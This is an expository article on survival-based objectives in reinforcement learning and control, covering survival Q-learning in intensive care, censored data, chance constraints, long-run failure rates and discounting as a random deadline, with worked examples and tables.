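Yoshida reaches the same bound with a longer derivation that also gives the size of the gap. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the paths that the policy produces and the paths of the runs that survive. The bound is tight if the surviving runs are typical of the policy's runs. In the three-option example the bound is exact, because every agent that crosses to B and survives has followed the same path.

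In the experiment, an agent moves around a 3 × 3 grid that contains food and poison. Its battery level E ranges from 0 to 100, drops by 1 at every step and rises by 5 when the agent eats the food. Its chance of surviving a step is exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), and eating poison halves this. The reward is the log of the survival probability, which is −(E − 60)²/1000, with a further −0.69 for eating poison. Without poison, the agent is certain to survive a step at a level of 60 and has about a 10% chance of dying at 50 or 70. The agent does not know at first which object is food, and it can read its battery level only to the nearest 5 or so.

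The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation from experience. Every 1,000 episodes, Yoshida paused learning and tested the agent on another 1,000. Its median survival time grew with training, while an agent that acted at random lasted less than 25 steps. The trained agent kept its battery near 60 and avoided the poison, although it never received a positive reward for eating.

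The derivation applies penalties along the whole path, even after the agent would have died, whereas an episode in the experiment ends when the agent dies, so the agent avoids any later penalties. The learning method also discounts future rewards by 0.95 per step. The experiment shows that the reward works in a small world, but it does not test how close the bound comes to the best possible S(T).

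Maximizing the bound can favor the worse of two actions. For example, one action leads with equal probability to a state with a 0.99 chance of survival or to one with a 0.01 chance, while a second action always leads to a state with a 0.30 chance. The first action is better because its overall survival probability is 0.50. However, its expected log reward is (ln 0.99 + ln 0.01)/2, or about ln 0.10, which is lower than the second action's ln 0.30. An agent trained on the log reward therefore picks the second action. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the 0.01 state lowers the expected log reward far more than it lowers the overall survival probability.

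In a state with no chance of survival, the log of the survival probability is minus infinity. Any policy that might enter such a state scores minus infinity, however unlikely this is. If s(x) is 1 throughout the safe set and 0 outside it, the reward, like a ban on failure, cannot distinguish between policies that might fail. Yoshida avoids this by assuming that the survival probability is positive in every state.

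### Survival Q-functions in intensive care

An agent can also learn the survival probability directly, without taking the log. In *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, Nanayakkara (2022) does this for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The objective is the probability that a patient leaves intensive care alive.

The method adapts Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(x, a) for taking action a in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. Here that value is a survival probability:

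Q(x, a) = (1 − h(x, a)) × E[max over a′ of Q(x′, a′)]

where h(x, a) is the hazard in the next hour and x′ is the patient's next state. Q is 1 at discharge and 0 at death. This is the usual equation with a reward of 1 at discharge, except that 1 − h(x, a) takes the place of a fixed discount factor, so adapting existing software takes about one line of code. Nanayakkara proves that repeated use of the equation converges to a single solution if the hazard never falls below some positive number before discharge. Since the episode ends at discharge or death and not at a fixed time, the policy needs no clock.

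The equation is correct only if x′ is drawn from the states of patients who survive the hour. If the data also include transitions into death with a value of 0, the method counts the risk of death twice, once in h and once in the average.

The data cover 18,472 patients, of whom 1,828 died, with about 2.6 million hourly transitions. The actions are nine combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Nanayakkara first trained a neural network to predict the hazard. Deaths made up only 0.07% of the recorded states, so training sampled them far more often than they occurred. This helps the network identify dangerous states, but it also inflates the predicted hazards unless they are rescaled. The resulting Q-values may rank patients well without being accurate probabilities.

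Nanayakkara compared the survival values with values from a standard method that receives +1 for discharge and −1 for death. With both sets rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the survival values separated patients who lived from those who died much more clearly. The standard method gave patients in their last 24 hours a median value above 0.75. The clearer separation makes the survival values easier for a doctor to believe, but a method can overestimate every value and still rank the actions correctly. Nanayakkara does not claim that the learned treatments are better than those the doctors chose.

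### Learning from unfinished episodes

The hospital records show how each stay ended. In many other data sets, recording stops before the event of interest, which statisticians call right-censoring. If a run stops after 100 steps without failing, its failure time τ is unknown but greater than 100.

Suppose an engineer tests ten identical robots for at most 100 steps each. Four fall, at steps 20, 40, 60 and 80, and six are still walking at the end. Averaging only the four that fell gives a mean of 50 steps. Counting the other six as falling at step 100 gives a mean of 80. Both averages underestimate the mean time to a fall, because those six robots would have walked for more than 100 steps.

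Hazards allow the engineer to use all the data correctly. A run that fails at step t has the probability of surviving every earlier step times the hazard at the last one. A run that stops safely after c steps contributes only the probability of surviving those c steps:

failure at t: (1 − h(0)) × … × (1 − h(t − 2)) × h(t − 1)

still safe at c: (1 − h(0)) × … × (1 − h(c − 1))

Fitting the model means choosing the hazards that maximize the product over all runs. If the hazard is constant, the best estimate is the number of failures divided by the total number of steps observed. For the robots this is 4/800, or 0.5% per step, which implies a mean time to failure of 200 steps.

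The estimate relies on recording ending for reasons unrelated to the risk of failure. If the engineer stops a test whenever a robot starts to wobble, many of the tests recorded as ending safely would soon have ended in a fall, and the estimated hazard is too low. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) notes that censoring often depends on the customer's characteristics, for example in data on customers who leave a service, and that methods that ignore this can be biased.

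A simpler approach trains a network to predict whether a run survives a given horizon. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) does this with randomly drawn horizons, for agents that must reach goals without failing. If recording stops before the horizon, the method counts the run as a survivor, which makes the estimate too high. For the ten robots and a horizon of 150 steps, it would give a survival probability of 60%, whereas a constant hazard of 0.5% per step gives 47%.

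The same statistics work when the event is one that the agent wants. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, build on an earlier method, SVL, that treats reaching a goal as the event. The "survival curve" is then the probability that the agent has not yet arrived, and the agent tries to make it fall quickly. With a penalty of 1 for every step before arrival, the value of an action is

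−Σ γ^t P(arrival time > t)

where γ is the discount factor. A neural network predicts the hazard of arrival at each future step, given the state, the action and the goal. Runs that end before the agent reaches the goal enter the likelihood as censored examples.

This objective ignores what happens after arrival. In simulation, a humanoid robot learned to reach the goal in every run, but by lunging at full speed and falling over. An arm that had to push a cube to a target hit the cube so hard that it slid past the target. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues corrected this by redefining the event as staying at the goal for k steps in a row. With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of its 1,000 steps at the goal.

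The survival method spent substantially more time at the goal than contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns to recognize which states tend to come later in the same run, in 7 of 12 environments. In a maze with four times the usual dimensions, the survival method succeeded in over 80% of runs, compared with under 30% for contrastive reinforcement learning. It did poorly on a hard version of the pushing task, where random exploration seldom made the arm touch the cube. Its survival curves also mix several policies, because the network trains on stored runs from earlier stages of learning.

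A successor, *ChronoSRL* (2026), predicts hazards over a fixed window of future steps and also predicts how close the agent stays to the goal. The hazard-based value doesn't penalize time after the window, so under that value alone, arriving just after the window is no better than never arriving.

### Limiting risk while minimizing another cost

Often survival is not the only aim. An airline wants to save fuel, but not at the price of more than a tiny risk of a crash. Chance-constrained control minimizes an expected cost subject to

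S(T) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the largest acceptable probability of failure. A common approximation is Boole's inequality, which replaces the probability of ever being unsafe with the sum of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step. This is cautious, sometimes extremely so. A system that leaves the safe set for ten steps counts ten times in the sum, although it has failed only once.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues solve the problem without this approximation. They add a penalty p for failure, use dynamic programming to find the policy that minimizes cost plus expected penalty, and then search for the smallest p that makes the policy safe enough. They show that the optimal policy may have to be a random choice, made once at the start, between two deterministic policies.

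In the three-option example, suppose crossing to B uses one unit of fuel, staying uses none, and the agent must survive 100 steps with probability at least 40%. Staying gives a 36.6% chance of survival and crossing gives 42.6%. The agent stays if the penalty is below about 16.6 and crosses if it is higher. No deterministic policy selected by a penalty gives exactly 40%, but crossing with probability 56.5% does, and it uses 0.565 units of fuel on average.

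Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, prove a related result for continuous time. In their setting, no random choice is needed: with the right penalty, the best policy for the penalized problem also solves the constrained one exactly. The proof has three main conditions:

- Noise must enter the system through the same channels as control, and control must be cheaper where noise is stronger.
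- Some policy must keep the probability of failure strictly below the limit.
- The failure probability must change continuously as the penalty changes. They conjecture that this holds under mild conditions but do not prove it.

The fuel example violates the third condition, since the survival probability jumps from 36.6% to 42.6% at a single value of the penalty.

The first condition makes the dynamic programming equation linear after a logarithmic change of variable, much as in Lefebvre's problems. The solution is then an average over random paths of the uncontrolled system, with more weight on low-cost paths that stay safe. A computer can simulate these paths in parallel and use them to estimate both the best control and its probability of failure. Patil and colleagues' algorithm raises the penalty if that probability is above the limit, lowers it if it is below, and repeats.

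#### When failing is cheap

Under a chance constraint, the optimal policy may choose an action that is certain to fail, because a failed run can cost less than a successful one. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example in which one action costs nothing and always fails, while the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25%, the lowest-cost policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, so half of all runs use the action that always fails. The same incentive remains when cost stops accumulating at failure, as in the formulation of Patil and colleagues.

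If only successful runs counted toward the average cost, a controller could lower it by crashing whenever a run's cost became high. Schmid, Miller and colleagues instead let the optimization give each run a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies both its cost and its contribution to the success rate. A high-cost run can have a weight of 0 whether or not it crashes, so the controller gains nothing by crashing. In the one-step example, always taking the action that costs 1 is now optimal. The coin toss is equally good by this measure, and a second optimization can select the safer of the two.

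The new problem becomes an ordinary constrained decision process once the state includes the cost so far, and an optimal policy exists under standard continuity conditions. For a continuous system, the computer has to divide the state space into a grid, which can make the true success rate lower than the calculated one. The upper bound on this shortfall is proportional to both the number of steps and the grid spacing.

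In simulations, a wheeled robot had 15 steps to reach a target among obstacles, with a required success rate of 60%. The cost was the total of its speed commands.

| Course | Failed runs, standard method | Failed runs, new method | Successful runs, standard method | Successful runs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
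| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

Under the standard method, failed runs had almost no cost because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point. Under the new method, the robot failed while attempting shortcuts, and its successful runs had a lower cost than those under the standard method. The standard method still had the lower average cost over all runs on every course, as expected, since it minimizes that average. Which method is better depends on whether the cost of a failed run matters. If an aircraft crashes, the fuel it used doesn't matter, but if a building gets slightly too warm, the energy saved still does.

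#### No deadline at all

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) extends the constraint to an infinite horizon. It adds two bits to the state, one that records whether the system has been safe so far and one that is 1 only at the first violation. The second bit sums over time to 1 if the system ever fails and 0 otherwise, so its expected sum is the probability of ever failing. The constraint then becomes a limit on an expected sum of costs. This is useful only if some policy has a positive chance of surviving forever, which rules out any system with a bounded safe set and persistent unbounded noise.

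## The long-run failure rate, and when the objectives disagree

If every policy eventually fails, S(T) tends to zero under all of them as T grows, but it can fall at different speeds. A third objective is to make it fall as slowly as possible. The long-run failure rate is

r = −lim (1/t) ln S(t) as t → ∞

and the best policy is the one with the smallest r. With a constant hazard h, S(t) = (1 − h)^t and r = −ln(1 − h), which is close to h when h is small. A hazard of 1% per step, for example, gives a rate of 1.005%. The designer does not have to pick a horizon, because r describes the whole tail of the survival curve.

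### The largest eigenvalue

With several safe states, r comes from the matrix Q of one-step probabilities between them. An eigenvalue of Q is a number λ (no longer Lefebvre's reward) such that, for some nonzero vector, multiplying by Q has the same effect as multiplying by λ. Suppose that the starting state is random, with probabilities μ that satisfy

μQ = λμ

The left-hand side lists the probabilities of being in each safe state one step later. They add up to λ, so the system survives the step with probability λ. If it survives, its state again has the distribution μ. The hazard is therefore 1 − λ at every step, S(t) = λ^t, and the expected time to failure is 1/(1 − λ). Mathematicians call μ a quasi-stationary distribution because the state's distribution, conditional on survival, stays the same while the probability of survival shrinks.

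*Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) also proves that, for a system that starts from μ, the failure time is independent of how the system fails. Learning whether a robot slipped or hit a wall would then give no information about how long it had walked.

Most systems start from some particular state, not from μ. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which *Preferential relocations enhance survival for Markov chains with killing* (2026) uses in this form, describes what happens to them. For large t, the probability of going from safe state i to safe state j in t steps is approximately

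c_i λ^t μ_j

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Q and c_i is a positive number that depends only on the starting state. Adding up over j gives S(t) ≈ c_i λ^t. Whatever the start, the distribution of the survivors approaches μ and the hazard approaches 1 − λ. The long-run failure rate is −ln λ.

The theorem requires that every safe state can reach every other without passing through failure, and that the system is not locked into a fixed cycle. *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) states the convergence without the second condition, but convergence can fail when the system is locked into a cycle. For example, if a system alternates between two safe states with hazards of 10% and 20%, its hazard alternates between those values forever.

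The first condition fails if the system can leave a group of safe states for another but cannot return, as in the three-option example, where an agent cannot leave a refuge. *Selection principles for quasi-stationary distributions and reinforcement processes* (2026) studies chains of this kind, in which each group has its own largest eigenvalue. The long-run rate then depends on where the system starts, because only the groups it can reach from there affect the rate.

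### The coin game

In Saglam and Byl's coin game, which ends when two heads come up in a row, the rows of Q are (0.99, 0.01) for "tails last" and (0.99, 0) for "one head". The eigenvalues of Q solve λ² − 0.99λ − 0.0099 = 0. The larger one is about 0.999901, so the long-run hazard is 0.0099% per flip. A game that starts from the quasi-stationary distribution lasts 10,099 flips on average, compared with 10,100 from "tails last" and 10,000 from "one head".

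In that distribution the probability of "tails last" is 0.9901. As Saglam and Byl point out, this is slightly more than the coin's 99% chance of tails. A flip of heads sometimes ends the game, so the last flip is tails slightly more often among the games that continue.

The long-run hazard is the average of the hazards in the separate states, weighted by μ. *Correcting for Non-Markovian Asymptotic Effects using Markovian Representation* (2017) shows this for machines that break down. In the coin game, "tails last" has a hazard of zero and "one head" has a hazard of 1%. The game spends only 0.99% of its time in "one head", so the long-run hazard is 0.0099 × 1%, which comes entirely from that state.

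The other eigenvalue, −0.0099, determines how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. Each flip shrinks this effect by about 99%, and the game lasts about 10,000 flips, so the hazard is almost constant for nearly the whole game.

### When a system forgets its start

Saglam and Byl measure this with a "memory constant", the ratio

(1 − λ) / (1 − |λ′|)

where λ′ is the next-largest eigenvalue in absolute size. It compares the time that the system takes to forget its start with the time that it takes to fail. The ratio is about 1/10,000 for the coin game. If it is close to 1, the system tends to fail before its hazard has settled, a case that *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (2011) also describes for populations that die out early.

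Their example of a large ratio is a traveller who each day stays in a city or moves to a connected one, with probabilities proportional to population. The tour ends when the traveller reaches Istanbul. The memory constant is 0.37. The mean time to reach Istanbul is 7.5 days from the quasi-stationary distribution, but a single number describes such a system badly because the mean ranges from 1.3 days starting in Athens to 10.7 starting in Madrid.

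They then suppose that Paris has a billion inhabitants, which keeps the traveller there most of the time. The overall mean rises to 10,823 days and the memory constant falls to about 0.0001. The means from London, Madrid, Berlin, Rome and Paris are all within 2% of the overall mean. From Kiev, however, the mean is only 2,121 days, because about four travellers in five go straight on to Istanbul and the fifth gets back to Berlin and then Paris. The factor c_i for Kiev is therefore about 0.2. Quick forgetting makes the later hazard independent of the starting city, but the starting city still affects the chance of surviving until then.

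For systems that fail rarely and usually start in a safe region, c_i is close to 1 and a single eigenvalue gives both the hazard and the mean time to failure. Finding this eigenvalue also takes less computation than finding the means for all states, which requires solving a large system of equations. Byl and Tedrake used this method for walkers that last a billion steps.

### What the mean hides

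Even when the hazard is constant, the mean is a poor guide to how long a single run lasts. The probability that a run outlasts the mean is λ^(1/(1−λ)), which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, when failures are rare. Most runs end before the mean. The standard deviation is the mean multiplied by √λ, so in the coin game it is 10,098.5 flips, while the mean is 10,099.

| Share of games that have ended | Number of flips |
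|---|---|
| 1% | about 101 |
| 10% | about 1,064 |
| 50% | about 7,000 |
| 90% | about 23,250 |

One game in ten ends within about a tenth of the mean game length, and one in a hundred within about a hundredth. A 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps therefore requires a mean of about 100,000 steps.

Saglam and Byl extend such bounds from steps to any quantity that accumulates along the way, such as energy or distance, by multiplying the number of steps by the average amount per step. With the enlarged Paris, the traveller covers about 326,000 km in 10,823 days, or 30 km a day. The tour has a 99% chance of lasting more than 108 days, so they conclude that it has the same chance of exceeding 3,200 km. This approximation is rough for such a short tour because the traveller leaves Paris on fewer than 2% of days, so the distance covered in 108 days depends on about two trips.

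### Choosing the policy with the best eigenvalue

Each fixed policy has its own matrix Q, so minimizing the long-run failure rate means choosing the policy whose matrix has the largest λ. The dynamic programming equation is

λψ(x) = max over actions a of Σ P(y | x, a) ψ(y)

where the sum runs over the safe next states y, and both the number λ and the positive function ψ are unknown. A solution exists if there are finitely many states and actions and, under every policy that uses one fixed action per state, each safe state can reach every other.

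A short argument shows that no policy can do better. If failure counts as zero, the expected value of ψ after one step is at most λψ(x), whatever the agent does. After t steps it is at most λ^t ψ(x). Since ψ is at least min ψ in every safe state,

S(t) ≤ λ^t ψ(x) / min ψ

This holds even for policies that depend on time or history. If the agent always takes a maximizing action, the one-step inequality becomes an equality, so S(t) is at least λ^t ψ(x)/max ψ. The agent's long-run failure rate is therefore −ln λ, the lowest possible.

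A more demanding comparison uses the survival curves themselves. In *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019) say that one policy "overtakes" another if it has the higher survival probability at every sufficiently late time. They assume that every action can lead to every state, and that the transition probabilities are random draws from a continuous distribution, which rules out exact ties. Under these assumptions, the policy with the largest eigenvalue is deterministic and overtakes every other policy that does not change over time, including randomized ones. They prove this in full for reaching a target, and state that the proof for avoiding failure is almost identical.

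When there are ties, a policy that no other overtakes may not exist. In one of their examples, the agent normally faces a 50% hazard at each step, but it can once take a detour, which is a risk-free step followed by a step with a 75% hazard. A quarter of runs survive the detour, the same as for two ordinary steps, so the detour improves the chance of being alive only between its two steps. If a policy chooses at random at every step, some of its runs are always at that halfway point, and there is always another policy with more runs there at all late times. All these policies have the same long-run failure rate.

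### Controlled diffusions

For continuous time, Arapostathis and Borkar (2020), in *A variational characterization of the optimal exit rate for controlled diffusions*, studied how slowly a controlled diffusion can leave a region. They make these assumptions:

- The region is bounded and has a smooth edge.
- Noise acts in every direction at every point.
- The control comes from a closed and bounded set (more precisely, a compact one) and affects the drift but not the noise.

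Under these assumptions, the lowest possible exit rate is the same from every starting point. For the one-dimensional drift example, where the push u has a maximum size of 1, it is the number r in

0 = rΨ + max over u of [uΨ′] + ½Ψ″

where Ψ is positive inside the interval and zero at its edges. A policy that does not change over time is optimal if and only if it attains the maximum at almost every point. Arapostathis and Borkar take this result for unchanging policies from earlier work and observe that the proof also covers policies that depend on the past.

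In the drift example Ψ falls from the centre towards both edges, so the best control is again to push towards the centre at full strength. Solving the equation gives these rates:

| Half-width d | Exit rate, no control | Exit rate, best control | 1/rate, best control | Mean exit time from the centre, best control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.0416 | 24.0 | 24.8 |
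| 3 | 0.137 | 0.00509 | 197 | 198 |

As exits become rarer, the mean from the centre approaches 1/r.

The exit rate also measures how hard it is to keep the system inside the region forever. In *Quasistationary Distributions and Ergodic Control Problems*, Budhiraja, Dupuis and colleagues (2021) add a push u of unlimited size to a diffusion, with a penalty of ½u² per unit of time. They prove that the smallest average penalty for keeping the system inside forever equals the exit rate of the original diffusion. This explains the critical reward of π²/8 in Lefebvre's problem, which is the exit rate of Brownian motion from (−1, 1), or 1.23 in the table. The push with the smallest average penalty produces the same motion as conditioning the original diffusion on never leaving. Arapostathis and Borkar's main theorem gives a similar formula for a diffusion that already has a controller.

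The assumption about noise excludes many machines, such as chains of linked parts in which a disturbance enters only the first part and reaches the others through it. Befekadu and Antsaklis (2014), in *On the minimum exit rate for a diffusion process*, study such chains, but prove the eigenvalue result for a modified model with a small amount of noise added to every part.

In *Analysis of Controlled Biological Switches via Stochastic Motion Planning*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Milias-Argeitis and Chatterjee applied the theory to a simulated pair of genes that suppress each other. Without control, the cell settles into a state where one of the two proteins dominates. The controller changes how fast the cell makes each protein to keep the cell near the unstable balance between them.

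They computed the probability of survival backwards from a deadline. The solution soon settled into a fixed shape, which then shrank by a constant factor per unit of time. They took Ψ from the shape and r from the rate of shrinking, and so obtained a policy that does not depend on the time left. The exit rate was lowest when the controller could adjust both proteins, higher when it could adjust one, and highest without control. The control also changes the strength of the noise in this model, so Arapostathis and Borkar's theorem does not strictly apply.

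### Populations that eventually die out

Champagnat and Claisse (2018), in *On the link between infinite horizon control and quasi-stationary distributions*, study populations whose birth and death rates depend on a control, as when conservationists try to keep an endangered species alive. The population size has no upper limit, so Q would be an infinite matrix. They assume that the birth rate per individual and the average litter size are bounded, and that the total death rate grows faster than the population, which makes extinction certain. They also assume that, for any two nonzero sizes, the probability of moving from one to the other within one unit of time has a positive lower bound that holds for every control that depends only on the current size. The controls must form a compact set on which the rates vary continuously.

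Under these assumptions, some control that depends only on the current population size achieves the lowest extinction rate, r_min, among all controls of that kind. Using the population's history cannot reduce the rate further.

The proof uses a family of objectives that includes the mean. Each moment before extinction earns a reward of 1, weighted by e^(βt) at time t, so the objective is the integral of e^(βt) S(t). With β = 0 this is the expected time to extinction, while a positive β gives later survival more weight. The optimal value becomes infinite as β approaches r_min, and in that limit only controls with the lowest extinction rate can be optimal. The mean and the long-run rate thus correspond to different weights on late survival.

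### Three objectives, three winners

In the three-option example, each objective selects a different policy:

| Objective | STAY | Cross to B | Cross to C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of surviving 50 steps | 0.605 | 0.548 | 0.329 | STAY |
| Expected time to failure, in steps | 100 | 141 | 101 | B |
| Long-run hazard per step | 1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | C |

STAY is the best choice at a horizon of 50 steps because that is too short for a crossing to be worthwhile. B becomes the best choice at 70 steps and C at 559.

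When survival times are averaged, long lives can offset early deaths. Of ten typical agents that cross to C, six die in the first step and the other four last 251 steps on average. Together the ten survive 1,010 steps, compared with 1,000 for ten agents that stay, so C has a slightly higher mean than STAY.

Early deaths do not affect the long-run rate. The survival curve for C is 0.4 × 0.996^(t−1), and the factor of 0.4 adds −(ln 0.4)/t to the average rate up to time t, a term that tends to zero as t grows. The rate would be the same if only one agent in a million survived the crossing, or if the agent waited 1,000 steps before crossing. It would also be the same if the agent chose C with a probability of one in a million and otherwise stayed, because nearly all of the survivors would eventually be in C.

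The long-run rate can therefore depend on what happens after most agents have failed. When C overtakes B at 559 steps, only about 4% of agents are still alive under either policy. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues give a similar example for an agent whose goal is to reach a target quickly. One action succeeds with probability 11% at every step. Another succeeds with probability 50% at the first step and 10% at each later one. The second action has the shorter mean time, 6 steps instead of 9.1, but the first has the better long-run rate. The first action becomes more likely to have reached the target only after 53 steps, when about 0.2% of runs have yet to reach it.

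Champagnat and Claisse weight later steps more heavily, which can change the best option from B to C. If each step counts w times as much as the one before, B is best until w reaches about 1.0027, and C is best above that. C's total becomes infinite when w reaches 1/0.996, or about 1.0040.

### When the objectives agree

All three objectives agree if one policy's survival curve is at least as high as every other's at all times. That policy has the best S(T) for every T, the largest sum, and a tail that falls no faster than any other's. This happens in the drift example when the system starts at the centre, because pushing inwards at full strength gives the best chance of still being inside at each time. It also happens when all the policies being compared have constant hazards, since the one with the lowest hazard has the highest curve.

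Survival curves that cross can still lead to the same choice. If failure is rare and the hazard settles quickly, the mean is approximately

c_i / (1 − λ)

The mean and the long-run rate then rank two policies the same way whenever the ratio between their hazards is larger than the ratio between their starting factors c_i. For B and C, the starting factors are about 0.70 and 0.40, a ratio of 1.75, but the ratio between their hazards is only 1.25, so B has the longer mean time to failure. If the hazard in refuge C were below about 0.29% instead of 0.4%, C would have the longer mean time as well as the lower hazard.

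Agreement with S(T) also requires a long enough horizon. Under the same approximation, the policy with the larger eigenvalue λ₂ but the smaller starting factor c₂ has the better chance of survival once T exceeds

ln(c₁/c₂) / ln(λ₂/λ₁)

where c₁ and λ₁ belong to the other policy. This horizon is short if both policies are almost equally safe at the start, and very long if the eigenvalues are nearly equal.

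## Discounting as a constant chance of termination

Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Designers often do this only to keep the total reward finite, as Byl and Tedrake did for their walker. But γ can also be read as the probability of surviving each step, because the expected total reward is the same if rewards are not discounted and the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ.

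### The proof

Let r_0, r_1, r_2, … be the rewards of a run under some policy. They may be random, but no reward exceeds some fixed size. Let N be a random deadline that is independent of the run and has

P(N = t) = (1 − γ)γ^t for t = 0, 1, 2, …

With this geometric deadline, the run stops with probability 1 − γ after each reward, independently of what happened before. To reach step t, it must continue t times in a row, so P(N ≥ t) = γ^t.

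The run collects r_t exactly when N ≥ t. The expected total up to and including the deadline is therefore

E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_N] = Σ E[r_t] P(N ≥ t) = Σ γ^t E[r_t]

where the sums run over all t from 0 to infinity. The right-hand side is the expected discounted reward of a run that never stops, which completes the proof.

The proof uses both assumptions. Because N is independent of the run, the chance of collecting r_t does not depend on how large r_t is, so the mean reward collected at step t is that chance times the mean of r_t. Because the rewards are bounded, the infinite sum converges and its mean is the sum of the means. For a reward of 1 at every step, both sides equal 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

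Andrews and Vladimirsky (2014), in *Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes*, prove the identity in much the same way for a controller that minimizes costs. They also include a cost q that depends on the state where the process randomly stops. On average, this is the same as adding (1 − γ)q to the cost of each step, with q evaluated at the state the step leads to.

In continuous time, the deadline has a constant hazard rate λ (no longer an eigenvalue). The probability that it has not arrived by time t is e^(−λt), which matches γ^t if

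γ = e^(−λ)

A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.01005 per step. The formula also shows how to adjust γ when the step length changes. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a discount factor of 0.99 implies termination after about 10 seconds on average. If the designer shortens the steps to 0.01 seconds without changing γ, the average time to termination falls to about one second. To keep it at 10 seconds, the designer must raise γ to 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999.

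### Economists and foraging animals

Economists used the idea to study how people plan when they do not know how long they will live. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, weighted the benefit of consumption at each age by the probability of being alive at that age. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, showed that this weighting results from averaging lifetime utility over the possible times of death, if lifetime utility is the sum of the utilities at each moment until death.

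Yaari's model also allows for impatience, a preference for earlier consumption that would exist even without any risk of death. The total discount rate is then the mortality rate plus the rate of impatience. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* leaves out impatience, so the survival probabilities are the only discount.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) credits the identity in the theory of Markov decision processes to Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) gives the example of a foraging animal that a predator may kill at any time, whatever the animal does. This independence assumption is strong, since a real animal can usually lower its risk by feeding somewhere safer.

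### Outliving a random deadline

Suppose the agent receives an alive bonus of 1 for every step before failure. Its expected reward at step t is S(t), so the discounted total is Σ γ^t S(t). Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the weights into the probabilities of the geometric deadline:

(1 − γ) Σ γ^t S(t) = Σ P(N = t) P(τ > t) = P(τ > N)

An agent that maximizes a discounted alive bonus is therefore maximizing its chance of outliving a random deadline. The same probability can be found from the failure time. An agent that fails at step τ misses the deadline if N ≥ τ, which has probability γ^τ, so

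P(τ > N) = 1 − E[γ^τ]

where γ^τ counts as zero if the agent never fails. Byl and Tedrake's discount factor of 0.9 implies a deadline with a mean of only 9 steps. They were in effect maximizing the walker's chance of outlasting that deadline, although some of their walkers last a billion steps.

For the three-option example, the discounted totals are

STAY: 1/(1 − 0.99γ)

Cross to B: 1 + 0.7γ/(1 − 0.995γ)

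Cross to C: 1 + 0.4γ/(1 − 0.996γ)

Multiplying each by 1 − γ gives the chance of outliving the deadline.

| Discount factor γ | Mean deadline, in steps | STAY | Cross to B | Cross to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 91.7% | 70.3% | 44.7% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 50.3% | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 9.1% | 11.8% | 8.1% |

STAY is best up to a γ of about 0.993, and crossing to B is best above that. At that γ the random deadline has a mean of about 141 steps, whereas with a fixed deadline crossing to B is already best at 70 steps. The random deadline has to be later on average because, even with a mean of 141 steps, it falls before step 70 about 39% of the time, and an agent with so little time does better to stay.

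No discount factor below 1 selects C, although C is best for every fixed deadline of 559 steps or more. Suppose the random deadline has a mean of a million steps. Almost every agent fails before the deadline, and the few that outlive it do so because it came within their first few hundred steps. The deadline is about equally likely to come at any of those steps, so the chance of success is close to (1 − γ) times the sum of S(t). The policy with the largest mean time to failure therefore has the highest chance of success.

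#### As γ approaches 1

In general, as γ approaches 1, Σ γ^t S(t) approaches Σ S(t), which is the expected time to failure. If two policies have different finite means, the one with the larger mean also has the larger discounted total once γ is close enough to 1. The required γ depends on the problem, and a designer seldom knows it in advance.

Discounting also ranks policies that may never fail. If s is the probability of never failing, the discounted total can be split into two parts:

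Σ γ^t S(t) = s/(1 − γ) + Σ γ^t (S(t) − s)

As γ approaches 1, the term s/(1 − γ) grows without limit, so the policy with the larger s ranks higher. If two policies have the same s, the remaining sum determines their ranking. The remedy for infinite means described earlier gives the same ranking.

With finitely many states and actions, a single policy is optimal for all γ sufficiently close to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this result to David Blackwell, and such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. In the three-option example, crossing to B is Blackwell optimal.

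### Equal averages, different risks

The identity holds only for expected values. If an agent never fails and earns 1 per step, its discounted total with γ = 0.99 is always 100. With a random deadline and no discounting, its total is N + 1, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 99.5, and is 10 or less in about one run in ten.

The difference does not matter to a risk-neutral decision maker, who cares only about the average. Puterman and Chan give the example of someone indifferent between a certain $100 and an even chance of $0 or $200. But many people would rather avoid a very short life than have an equal chance of a very long one, and Bommier argues that Yaari's model leaves out this preference.

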